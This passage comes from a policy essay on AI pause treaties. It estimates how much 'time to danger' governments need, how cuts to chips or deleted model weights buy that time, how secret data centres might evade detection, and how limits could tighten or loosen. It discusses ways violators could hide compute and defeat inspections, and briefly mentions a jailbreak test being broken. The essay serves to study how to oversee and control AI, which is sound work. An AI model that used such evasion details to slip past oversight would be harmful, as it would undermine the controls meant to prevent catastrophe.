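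A freeze has one advantage over the time standard because it needs no forecast. If experts' estimates of the time to danger for today's models ranged from two months to five years, the time standard would give governments little help in choosing a threshold, and they might do better to freeze development at its current level while they learn more.

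## How much time is enough, and whether it can still be had

The September 2026 post calls for a time to danger of at least two to three years, measured until full recursive self-improvement or a model that could help someone carry out a biological attack. It sets the real minimum at one year because institutions react slowly and many organizations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The extra one to two years allow for bad estimates. Governments could still respond if they aimed for three years and turned out to have one, but probably not if they aimed for one year and turned out to have four months.

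In both cases the estimate is three times too long. If a two-year estimate were wrong by the same factor, the real time would be eight months, which is below the post's own minimum. The post's reasoning therefore supports a threshold of three years, unless estimates can be shown to be accurate to within a factor of two.

The post describes its one-year minimum as somewhat arbitrary. A better minimum would be based on how long governments need to find and stop a violator, which depends heavily on whether the violator is hiding.

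### Open and secret violations

A government could break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and putting all its declared chips to work. It would move fast, but other governments wouldn't need time to detect the breach. In the last section's example, governments took three months to agree on what to do and two more to act, five months in total. If their estimate of the time to danger might be three times too long, they would want that estimate to be at least 15 months.

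A secret project has fewer chips and moves more slowly, but somebody has to discover it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what is visible at each size. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In a test, one program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

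Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

They assess whether inspectors can find a site, but not how long it takes. The time it takes matters for the target because extra time helps only if the chance of discovery keeps rising. A container full of chips doesn't look more suspicious from above after three years than after one month. But over time employees may quit and talk, and a longer project has to buy more spare parts.

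The nuclear record suggests that secret sites are a bigger worry than declared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. It presumes that intelligence agencies are much better than the IAEA at finding undeclared facilities, since they have more experience of spying, intercepting signals and watching supply chains. Outsiders can't easily tell how good those agencies would be at finding a secret data centre.

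Gan's model of an agreement between two countries gives a rough idea of how much a longer deadline helps. Monitoring is expensive, so each country will pay for only so much of it. In Gan's example, the most that both would accept finds a secret project after 18 months on average, with the same chance of discovery every month. That gives these chances of finding the project early enough:

| Time to danger | If governments respond at once | If they need five months to respond |
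|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% | 32% |
| 2 years | 74% | 65% |
| 3 years | 86% | 82% |

The 18-month figure depends on costs and benefits that Gan chose for illustration, and the model's deadline is the date when one country overtakes the other, not the date when AI reaches the danger level. But if discovery takes close to that long, one year is far too little, and even with three years nearly one violator in five would finish before being discovered.

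Deterrence takes less monitoring. In Gan's example with a 12-month deadline, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which is too often for an agreement meant to prevent an AI takeover.

Gan also assumes that a country will restart its own AI development if it discovers another country cheating. Restarting protects its position but puts both countries back in the race. Stopping the violator would take sanctions, sabotage or force, and Barnett warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to military action. A year might be plenty of time to shut down a data centre in a small state, but it is much less clear that three years would be enough to stop the United States or China.

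Governments will also worry about losing their lead, which could happen long before anyone reaches the danger level. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted, or only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. An agreement that kept everyone three years from danger could still collapse if one side feared the other would overtake it within a year.

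The tools for checking declared data centres are not ready either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying compliance with rules for data-centre AI appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which describes the AI Futures Project's scheme for a joint slowdown with China, puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. A pause that began now would have to rely at first on human inspectors, or on switching chips off and checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think switching chips off is reliable, but it prevents the chips from being used for any purpose.

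### Forecasts more than a decade apart

Most forecasters predict when leading companies, working at full speed, will reach some milestone. The authority would have to adjust those dates for a violator with fewer chips.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Later that month, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

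The two sides disagree less than those dates suggest, because full automation is a broader milestone. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which means about a 20% chance of something like the danger level within about two years. An authority that can't accept a one-in-five risk of acting too late therefore can't count on having two years, whichever forecast it believes.

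One group's forecasts can also move a long way in a short time. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, gave 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although its authors' medians were somewhat later. A reader commenting on the group's blog around the start of 2026 described the median date for automated coding as having moved from 2027 to 2031. By November the group expected something more impressive than automated coding in 2027. A treaty with limits tied to these forecasts would have relaxed those limits early in the year and had to tighten them sharply before the end of it.

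Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

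This is a reason to set the safety margin as the post does, by planning for less time than the best guess, but it doesn't show how large the margin should be. The revenue forecast was off by at least five months, which is much less than a factor of three, while the mathematics forecast was off by so much that the error is hard to express in months. Neither revenue nor mathematics scores measures how soon an AI could run its own research, and in METR's November tests, models were weaker at the judgment this requires. Eighteen months is also a short record, and forecasters who were recently wrong may now overcorrect.

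The effect on the rule is large. Suppose a frontier company would need T years to reach the danger level at full speed, and that progress rises with the square root of research computation, as in Gan's model. If the authority wants Y years, a violator may have at most (T/Y)² of that company's research computation:

| Time at full speed | Share allowed for a two-year target | Share allowed for a three-year target |
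|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 3% |
| 1 year | 25% | 11% |
| 18 months | 56% | 25% |
| 2 years | No cut | 44% |
| 13 years | No cut | No cut |

Forecasts differ so widely that a government could find one to support either shutting down most of the industry's chips or not pausing at all. Published estimates of Iran's breakout time ranged from six to 18 months, even though everyone agreed on the physics. For AI, the authority would have to decide beforehand how much risk it will accept and then use the early end of the forecasts, since averaging those of the AI Futures Project and Erdil would give a date that neither believes.

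### Destroying the strongest models

The post estimates that full recursive self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, so an authority that wants three years is one to two years short. Based on gut instinct, the post suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Claude Mythos and Fable 5.1. A pause that permitted GPT-6 could still work, according to the post, but would leave less room for error. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the list would now be longer.

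Destroying weights lowers the starting level for anyone who doesn't have another copy, and it stops competitors from distilling the model. But the starting level can't fall below the best open-weight model.

That floor is close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Deleting every closed model on sale would therefore set a violator back by three to seven months. Deleting the companies' stronger internal models too would gain more time against someone who might otherwise steal them, but outsiders don't know how far ahead those models are.

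These are months of progress at a frontier company's pace. By the square-root rule, a team with a hundredth of the computation would need ten times as long to make the same progress, so a rollback gains more time when chips are scarce. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the team would know which methods had succeeded and could train on any saved outputs of the deleted models.

The larger problem, which Barnett calls unsolved, is proving that the weights are gone. A government could delete every copy and still have no way to convince its rival. Training a frontier model puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records, someone with access to the hardware might recover weights by measuring its physical behavior, and the developer is better placed to do this than any thief.

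An authority that plans for the most capable violator should therefore assume that the company or its government kept a copy, in which case deleting the model adds nothing to the time to danger. Deletion would still slow everyone who never had the model. Anyone who kept a copy would also have to run it in secret, away from the monitored data centres that hold most of the chips.

### What chips can add

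The rest of the time has to come from restricting chips and research. Under the square-root rule, extending 18 months, the middle of the post's range, to three years means cutting the company's research computation to a quarter. If destroying models first adds three months, the authority could leave the company 34% of that computation, and if it adds six months, 44%.

The square-root rule is a guess. The table compares it with Greenblatt's formula from the section on chip caps, both when research labour stays the same and when it shrinks in proportion to the chips.

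| How speed changes with chips | Chips left if the time is to double | Chips left if it is to triple | Effect of halving the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.45, labour unchanged | 21% | 9% | Takes 37% longer |
| Square root | 25% | 11% | Takes 41% longer |
| In proportion | 50% | 33% | Takes twice as long |

The post's guess is that a pause with GPT-6 and N chips might leave about as much time as one with Fable 5.0 and 2N chips. By the square-root rule, this is true if a team starting from Fable 5.0 would need 41% longer to reach danger than one starting from GPT-6 with the same chips. If GPT-6 is one to two years from danger, the two models would have to be about five to ten months of progress apart. If they are only three months apart, GPT-6 would have to be about seven months from danger. If speed is instead proportional to chips, Fable 5.0 would have to be twice as far from danger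 as GPT-6. Trading an older model for more chips is reasonable in principle, but halving the chips probably gains more time than going back one model.

The calculation of time to danger has to include all the chips a violator could use. A company that may use only 15% of its computation for capabilities research still has the other 85%, and a government that left the agreement could switch those chips to research almost at once. Research caps slow companies that comply, but they add little to the time a government would need to reach dangerous capabilities after openly leaving the agreement.

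Under Plan A, companies and countries amass chips during the 2030s while an agreement forbids many software methods. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a project secretly using those methods could have superintelligence within a week.

Yet Plan A estimates more than a decade for a different violator, a secret project using untraced chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and expects a project with the other 1.5% to need that long to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The square-root rule gives a similar answer if the project's chips are compared with all the world's chips. With 1.5% of them, it would move at 12% of full speed, so 18 months of work would take 12 years.

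The hidden project looks more dangerous when compared with a single company. If the leading company had a fifth of the world's chips, a project with 1.5% of the total would move at 27% of the company's speed and need five and a half years. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. A single project with all of those would have a quarter as many chips as the company and need three years, which is the post's upper target.

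Smuggling is one reason to doubt the 1.5%. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). By comparison, 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. The Chinese government may know where most of the smuggled chips are, but it would have to declare them, and American inspectors would have few sales records to check the declaration against.

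If the danger level is 18 months away at full speed, governments can still meet their target. A secret project would need about three years or more to reach that level, and an open violator would need 18 months, compared with the 15 that governments would want. If the danger level is only nine months away, as some readings of the AI Futures Project's forecast would suggest, the secret project with a million chips would need only 18 months and an open violator would need nine. Stretching those nine months to 15 would mean taking away almost two-thirds of the open violator's chips before the violation began.

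Restrictions on research are mainly a way to keep these times from shrinking. They would add little on the first day of a pause, because a violator could use every method that researchers had already found. Barnett thinks governments would need them for any restraint lasting more than a few months. Other countries might notice if top researchers disappeared into a secret program, because few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments may be no more willing to open classified research programs to inspectors than military data centres.

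### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement preserves access to current AI applications, which is one of its main political attractions. A three-year target might take away the strongest of those applications. Security teams, among others, would then lose the frontier models they use to find and fix flaws, while attackers could keep using open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

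An AI company that lost most of its chips might still be able to serve its customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, serving customers and detecting misuse take up 23% of an AI company's computation. If the company lost three-quarters of its chips and stopped nearly all research, it could still serve about as many people as before. But it couldn't grow, which is what its investors paid for. Barnett points out that the investment in data centres assumes continued progress, and that people will give up more by restraining AI as businesses, armies and the public come to depend on it.

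Astral Codex Ten also describes the risks of going too slowly. Arms control agreements tend to break down after a few years or decades, and a world without advanced AI would still face nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent. A tighter threshold increases both risks, because it blocks more of the useful AI and gives each country a stronger reason to leave the agreement.

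The safety benefit of all this is very uncertain. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. A 24-month pause cuts it to 7%, but only if the danger ends when the first country safely reaches the most advanced level. If the second country's development remains dangerous after that, the probability is 79%. Few governments would delete their best models for a benefit that depends on an assumption like this, unless they already thought the alternative was very bad.

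Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because governments could lose the ability to restrain AI in the meantime. Barnett's paper *The Closing Window* sorts the ways this could happen by how hard they are to undo. A country that refuses inspections can change its mind, and inspectors can repair a monitoring system that someone has defeated. Chips are difficult to recover once they have spread, and algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. Barnett sees no reliable sign that would warn governments before they passed a point of no return.

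Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is broader than the post's, because it includes any model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Barnett doesn't think any existing model meets it, but METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research makes that view harder to defend. If an existing model does meet it, the time to danger is already zero.

The argument for acting before the evidence is clear could justify a pause at almost any date, including dates when it would have been a mistake. Barnett uses it to support more modest steps that don't halt anything: tracking chips, keeping their supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring hardware, requiring companies to report capabilities, and starting talks with China. These steps make sense on either forecast. Governments have time to do them well if Erdil's median is right, but if the AI Futures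 Project is right, the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for registering chips would use up much of the remaining time.

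## Moving the threshold while the pause runs

A limit might keep everyone three years from the danger level on the first day of a pause, but that gap would soon shrink if chip factories kept running. Governments and companies would own more chips each year, and anyone who broke the agreement could use them. The gap could also shrink if researchers found better training methods, legally or not, or if somebody published the weights of a forbidden model.

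The September 2026 post therefore argues that the authority running the pause should be able to tighten the threshold at any time. In one example, the most capable permitted model is Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and the best open-weight model is only as good as Model 5. Somebody then leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The post says the authority should strongly consider ordering Model 8 destroyed and making Model 7 the new limit. In another example, a rule-breaker releases an open-weight model above the permitted level, and the authority reduces the number of chips each owner may hold.

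The post calls the Model 8 example a toy because more efficient algorithms aren't the same as a more capable model. Cutting chips may be the better response, because it would also slow a government that had secretly kept a copy of Model 8, at least if inspectors know where its chips are. By the square-root rule, a method that makes computation go 20% further lets a violator work about 10% faster, which shortens three years to 33 months. The authority could restore the three years by cutting chips by about a sixth. If a leak tripled efficiency, the violator would need 21 months, and the authority would have to cut chips by two-thirds to restore the three years.

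### Chips that pile up

Growth in the number of chips is easier to foresee than a leak. Suppose chips double every six months, so that under the square-root rule research capacity doubles every year. Gan's equation for progress then gives the time a violator would need after the pause has run for d years:

T = log₂(1 + (2^T₀ − 1) / 2^d)

T₀ is how long a violator would have needed on the first day of the pause, and all times are in years. The formula assumes that methods stay the same and that the violator's chips keep multiplying during the breakout. The table starts from the post's upper target of three years.

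| Age of the pause | Months to danger if chips double every six months | If chips double every year | If the number of chips stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 year | 26 | 29 | 36 |
| 2 years | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| 3 years | 11 | 17 | 36 |

In the fastest case, the time to danger falls below the post's one-year minimum less than three years into the pause, even though no one improves a model or breaks a rule.

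The obvious remedy is to stop the number of chips from growing. The authority would have to limit each country's total rather than each owner's. Under a cap per owner, new owners could keep buying chips, and a government could still take over every data centre on its territory. For a hidden project, leaked methods are probably a bigger worry than chip growth, because it can't double its chips every six months without somebody noticing.

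### Two countries with a fixed gap

Gan works through a similar problem for two rival countries that agree to pause for 36 months when the follower is six months behind the leader. Both stop capabilities research and continue safety research, so the gap stays at six months until the follower secretly resumes capabilities research.

At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. There is less left to learn as the gap narrows, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months. Gan chose the learning rate to fit that 12-month figure, which is an input taken from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted.

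The follower's research speeds up as it gets more chips. A follower that waits a year before cheating needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that waits two years needs 5.7 months.

Suppose inspectors can find a secret project within ten months. On the first day of the pause, that leaves two months to spare. But if the follower starts cheating after a year, the inspectors might not find out until more than a month after it has drawn level. They would have met the agreement's standard, but that standard would no longer be strict enough to catch the follower in time.

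Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would sign such an agreement and keep it. In the example, each government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome for a government | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances while the other stays paused | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

If one government discovers in time that the other is cheating, it restarts its own program and both end up in a race. Monitoring has to make this likely enough to deter. With a probability p of timely discovery, a cheat can expect

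3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p reaches 32%.

Each government gains 1.5 from pausing together rather than racing, so neither will accept monitoring that also imposes a burden greater than 1.5. Under Gan's assumptions, that limit allows the monitoring described in the last section, which takes 18 months on average to find a secret project.

| When cheating starts | Months to catch up | Slowest average discovery that still deters | Chance of timely discovery at the most both will pay |
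|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 12.0 | 31 months | 49% |
| Month 6 | 10.3 | 27 months | 43% |
| Month 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 38% |
| Month 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 33% |
| Month 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 27% |

Finding a project can take longer, on average, than the catch-up time, because deterrence needs only about a one-in-three chance of finding it early enough. The agreement stops being worth its cost after month 18.9, and by month 24 even that chance of detection has become too expensive.

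If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the governments never sign. If the leader responds slowly, taking two months to restart, the limit moves earlier, from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

An agreement can also become more attractive over time. Gan considers one that commits both countries to the same safety research and verifies that they do it, which makes cooperation safer and extends the limit to month 25.5. Agreements are harder to sustain between closer rivals. At the original price of monitoring, a follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up too fast for any agreement to work.

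### How far to trust the dates

These dates are illustrative and sensitive to the inputs Gan chose. When Gan uses the risks from the paper's own simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race too. Its threat to restart is therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible. With these risks, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

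The catch-up times also measure only how long a follower takes to reach the leader's frozen level. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first if it restarts on schedule. Being overtaken is decisive in the game only because Gan assumes a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

Monitoring that is only just strong enough to deter cheating would also leave a determined cheat with its 68% chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10% on the first day, monitors would have to find a secret project after about five months on average. At Gan's price for monitoring, this would cost each government more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

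Whatever the exact numbers, if chips keep accumulating, inspectors have to get faster every year to provide the same protection. A treaty could set tightening deadlines from the start, for example by requiring inspectors to detect violations within ten months in the first year and within seven months in the second.

### What would trigger a change

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already gives an authority much of the information it would need. Governments update their registers of chips at least every 90 days. The technical body can test any model that developers train within the limits, and uses the results to judge whether the limits still make sense. It also watches for new ways of using old models, because a better prompting method could make a permitted model more capable without further training.

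But Scher and colleagues don't say how far a limit should move when the evidence changes. A time standard gives an answer. The authority recalculates the time to danger and tightens whatever will bring it back to the target. It could agree most of these responses in advance, along these lines:

| Change | How the authority finds out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A country's chips increase | Registers and factory records | Stop new installations or switch off older chips |
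| A better training method leaks | Monitored runs produce better models than their size predicts | Cut chips by the same factor as the gain |
| Someone releases an open-weight model above the limit | Testers download it | Recalculate from the new starting level and cut chips |
| A new technique makes a permitted model more capable | Testers re-examine permitted models | Restrict or withdraw the model |
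| Inspectors find a hidden cluster | Intelligence or a whistleblower | Assume that violators have more chips and inspect more often |

For an open-weight release, the size of the cut in the chip limit depends on how much time the model saves a violator. If the model shortens the violator's time from three years to 27 months, the new limit under the square-root rule is 56% of the old one.

None of these cuts affects chips that nobody has found. If a leak helps a hidden project, the authority can only try to find the project sooner, so faster inspections may be a better response than smaller data centres.

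The AI Futures Project proposes a risk-based trigger for American regulation. Independent assessors would estimate the risk of AI takeover from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps about 1% a month. It would tighten the maximum if China regulates too and relax it if China speeds up. This makes sense for a country regulating alone, but under a time standard the authority would have to tighten the threshold if a rival sped up, because it would have less time to respond.

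### Who decides, and how fast

If waiting would create a security risk, the draft treaty lets the head of the technical body act alone to change the limits on training computation, the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change takes effect at once but lasts only 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto that approval.

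The emergency power doesn't cover models that people already use, so going back from Model 8 to Model 7 would probably require a formal amendment supported by both governments. The treaty also has a general review every three years. In the fastest case above, the time to danger would fall from 36 months to 11 before the first review. Scher and colleagues say reviews may need to be more frequent.

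The Iran deal's rule for restoring sanctions worked the other way round. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese objections.

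Both arrangements have a 30-day period and a veto, but the veto has opposite effects. In the Iran deal, one government could use its veto to bring the restrictions back, while under the draft AI treaty, one government can use its veto to make a tighter limit lapse. The two governments with a veto under the treaty would also have to switch off the most chips, whereas Iran had no vote on its own sanctions.

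A treaty could copy the Iran clause by keeping an emergency limit in force until both governments agree to lift it. That would make a mistaken limit hard to undo, and Scher and colleagues worry that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. It would also give one unelected official a lot of power over two superpowers. Both governments are more likely to accept automatic cuts if they know in advance what the cuts will be, as Iran did with the sanctions. So a schedule like the one in the table could take effect automatically, with the 30-day power kept for unforeseen events.

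The veto causes a similar problem with inspections. Under the draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection, but the council can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Blocking one would look suspicious, and each country's intelligence agencies would still be watching the other country. But a schedule of automatic cuts is only useful if somebody can establish that a trigger has occurred.

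Even a well-designed clause may not achieve much. The return of sanctions in 2025 didn't get inspectors back into Iran's bombed enrichment sites.

### The case against an adjustable threshold

A government might refuse to sign a treaty that could shrink its AI industry at short notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, so they will want a plausible way out. They are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. An adjustable threshold makes this worse, because governments don't know when they sign how strict the limits will become.

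Companies face the same uncertainty. A data centre takes years to repay its cost, and few people would finance one if the authority might switch off half of it next year. Gan leaves this out of the calculations by assuming that computing power grows at a steady rate whatever governments do. Less investment would help the pause, since fewer chips would accumulate. But it would also leave fewer chips for running the models that the pause allows, and those models are much of what makes a pause tolerable. Cuts on a published schedule would do less damage, because investors could plan for them.

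Judgments about risk are also open to political pressure. The AI Futures Project expects companies to try to persuade risk assessors that their models are safe, and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that could resist. It also worries that an official who dislikes one company could use a judgment about risk to punish it, whereas a limit on computation applies to every company equally. Withdrawing a particular model, such as Model 8, has the same weakness, because its owner's competitors would benefit from its destruction. This is another reason to adjust chips first and models only when necessary.

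An adjustable threshold might also give people a reason to hide what they know. If a company reports a more efficient method and the authority responds by reducing the number of chips everyone may use, the next company will keep quiet. In a pause that bans such research, anyone who did it deliberately would hide the result anyway, so the rule mostly discourages reports from people who make a discovery by accident. The draft treaty calls for each country to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, and it protects whistleblowers. Rewarding those who report, or temporarily exempting them from the resulting cut, would probably encourage more of them to come forward.

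Someone could also set off a trigger on purpose. A country with few chips might release a strong open-weight model, knowing that the cut would hurt its rivals far more. If the authority could prove who was responsible, it could make that country bear most of the cut.

A fixed threshold avoids these problems, and it is easier to explain and to defend against lobbying. But it offers less protection each year unless chips and methods stop improving. Governments that want one would have to make it strict enough at the start to cover several years of improvement, and so give up more of AI's benefits from the first day.

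### Loosening the limits

The threshold can also move up. Suppose better monitoring lets governments find and stop a violator in two years instead of the three it takes now. By the square-root rule, they could then allow 2.25 times as many chips. Safety research could have a similar effect. If researchers learned to control a kind of model that had seemed dangerous, the danger level would rise, and everyone would be further from it.

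A time standard is meant to keep developers away from the danger level, so it includes no rule for when they may pass that level. Somebody has to decide separately when the pause has achieved its purpose.

Older treaties offer little help with this. Finke looked at eight sets of agreements, on subjects from nuclear missiles to the ozone layer, and found none that named particular conditions for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke then graded seven possible approaches to relaxing limits on AI:

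| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Can be verified | Leaves governments free | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
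| Conditions to be chosen later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is simple, but developers who expect the pause to end can spend the last months preparing to race. An absence of incidents is only weak evidence that ending the pause is safe, since the models in use during a pause may be much safer than the ones that would follow. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident.

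Of the conditions for moving the threshold, progress in safety tracks the risk best, but it is hard to test for. Finke cites a system that withstood 3,000 hours of attempts to make it misbehave, meaning that no single tester obtained harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the attempts were opened to anyone, several people succeeded within five days. An authority that relaxed its limits after the first test would have done so too early.

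Finke recommends setting the conditions for relaxing the limits later. A new organization would propose them during the five-year agreement, and they would have to deal with AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This reflects how little anyone knows now. But a government that wants the pause to end has little reason to agree to an extension, and the treaty would need to specify what happens if governments can't agree. An expiry date would also give opponents an easy argument, as it did in the Iran deal. A safer rule would keep the limits in place until governments agreed to change them, though some governments would then refuse to sign.

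Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe and a consensus among experts that the methods work. Finke warns that governments may not want to defer to experts, who could be more cautious than the governments or care about different risks.

The two proposals also differ on leaving early. Finke would let a government withdraw with four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about that time, and members would want to stay ahead of it. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, and the departing country must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The longer notice is much better for a time standard because it gives other governments an extra year, if the departing country respects it. But a country that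 leaves in order to race probably won't hand over or disable its chips first.

### The restart in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives dates for a complete pause and restart under Plan A, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

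The plan has two pauses. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 says that countries declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily halt all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Gan's main dates are a deal in 2029, a second pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and a restart in 2040.

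The 2035 pause is much later than a time standard would allow. AI that matches top human experts could do AI research itself, so by the post's definition it would already be at the danger level. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The authors accept this because they want capable AI to help with safety research, and they rely on inspections and chip controls to stop anyone from going further.

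Five years is also a long time to maintain a pause. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, and in Plan A countries keep amassing chips during the 2030s. Cheaper monitoring and shared safety research would help, but hardlyworking1 notes that a longer pause gives a defector more time to develop superintelligence in secret.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if the deal collapsed. Scher and colleagues mention a related option, in which each country can permanently switch off the other's large clusters. This would lengthen the time to danger more than any cut in research budgets, because a government that openly left the agreement would have to rebuild its chips first. Both governments would have to trust that the switches worked and that the other side wouldn't use them in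 an unrelated crisis.

If that arrangement failed, stored chips and unused methods could speed up the next race. Forethought points out that the harm from this depends on how dangerous AI would have been without Plan A. If extinction was already 99% likely, a faster race can't raise the risk much. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk was only 10%, a failed Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to avoid.

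A planned restart is less dangerous than a collapse because governments can raise the limits gradually, as Finke suggests. They could allow slightly larger training runs, test the resulting models, and wait before allowing more. After a collapse, each side would have to assume that the other was already using everything it had.
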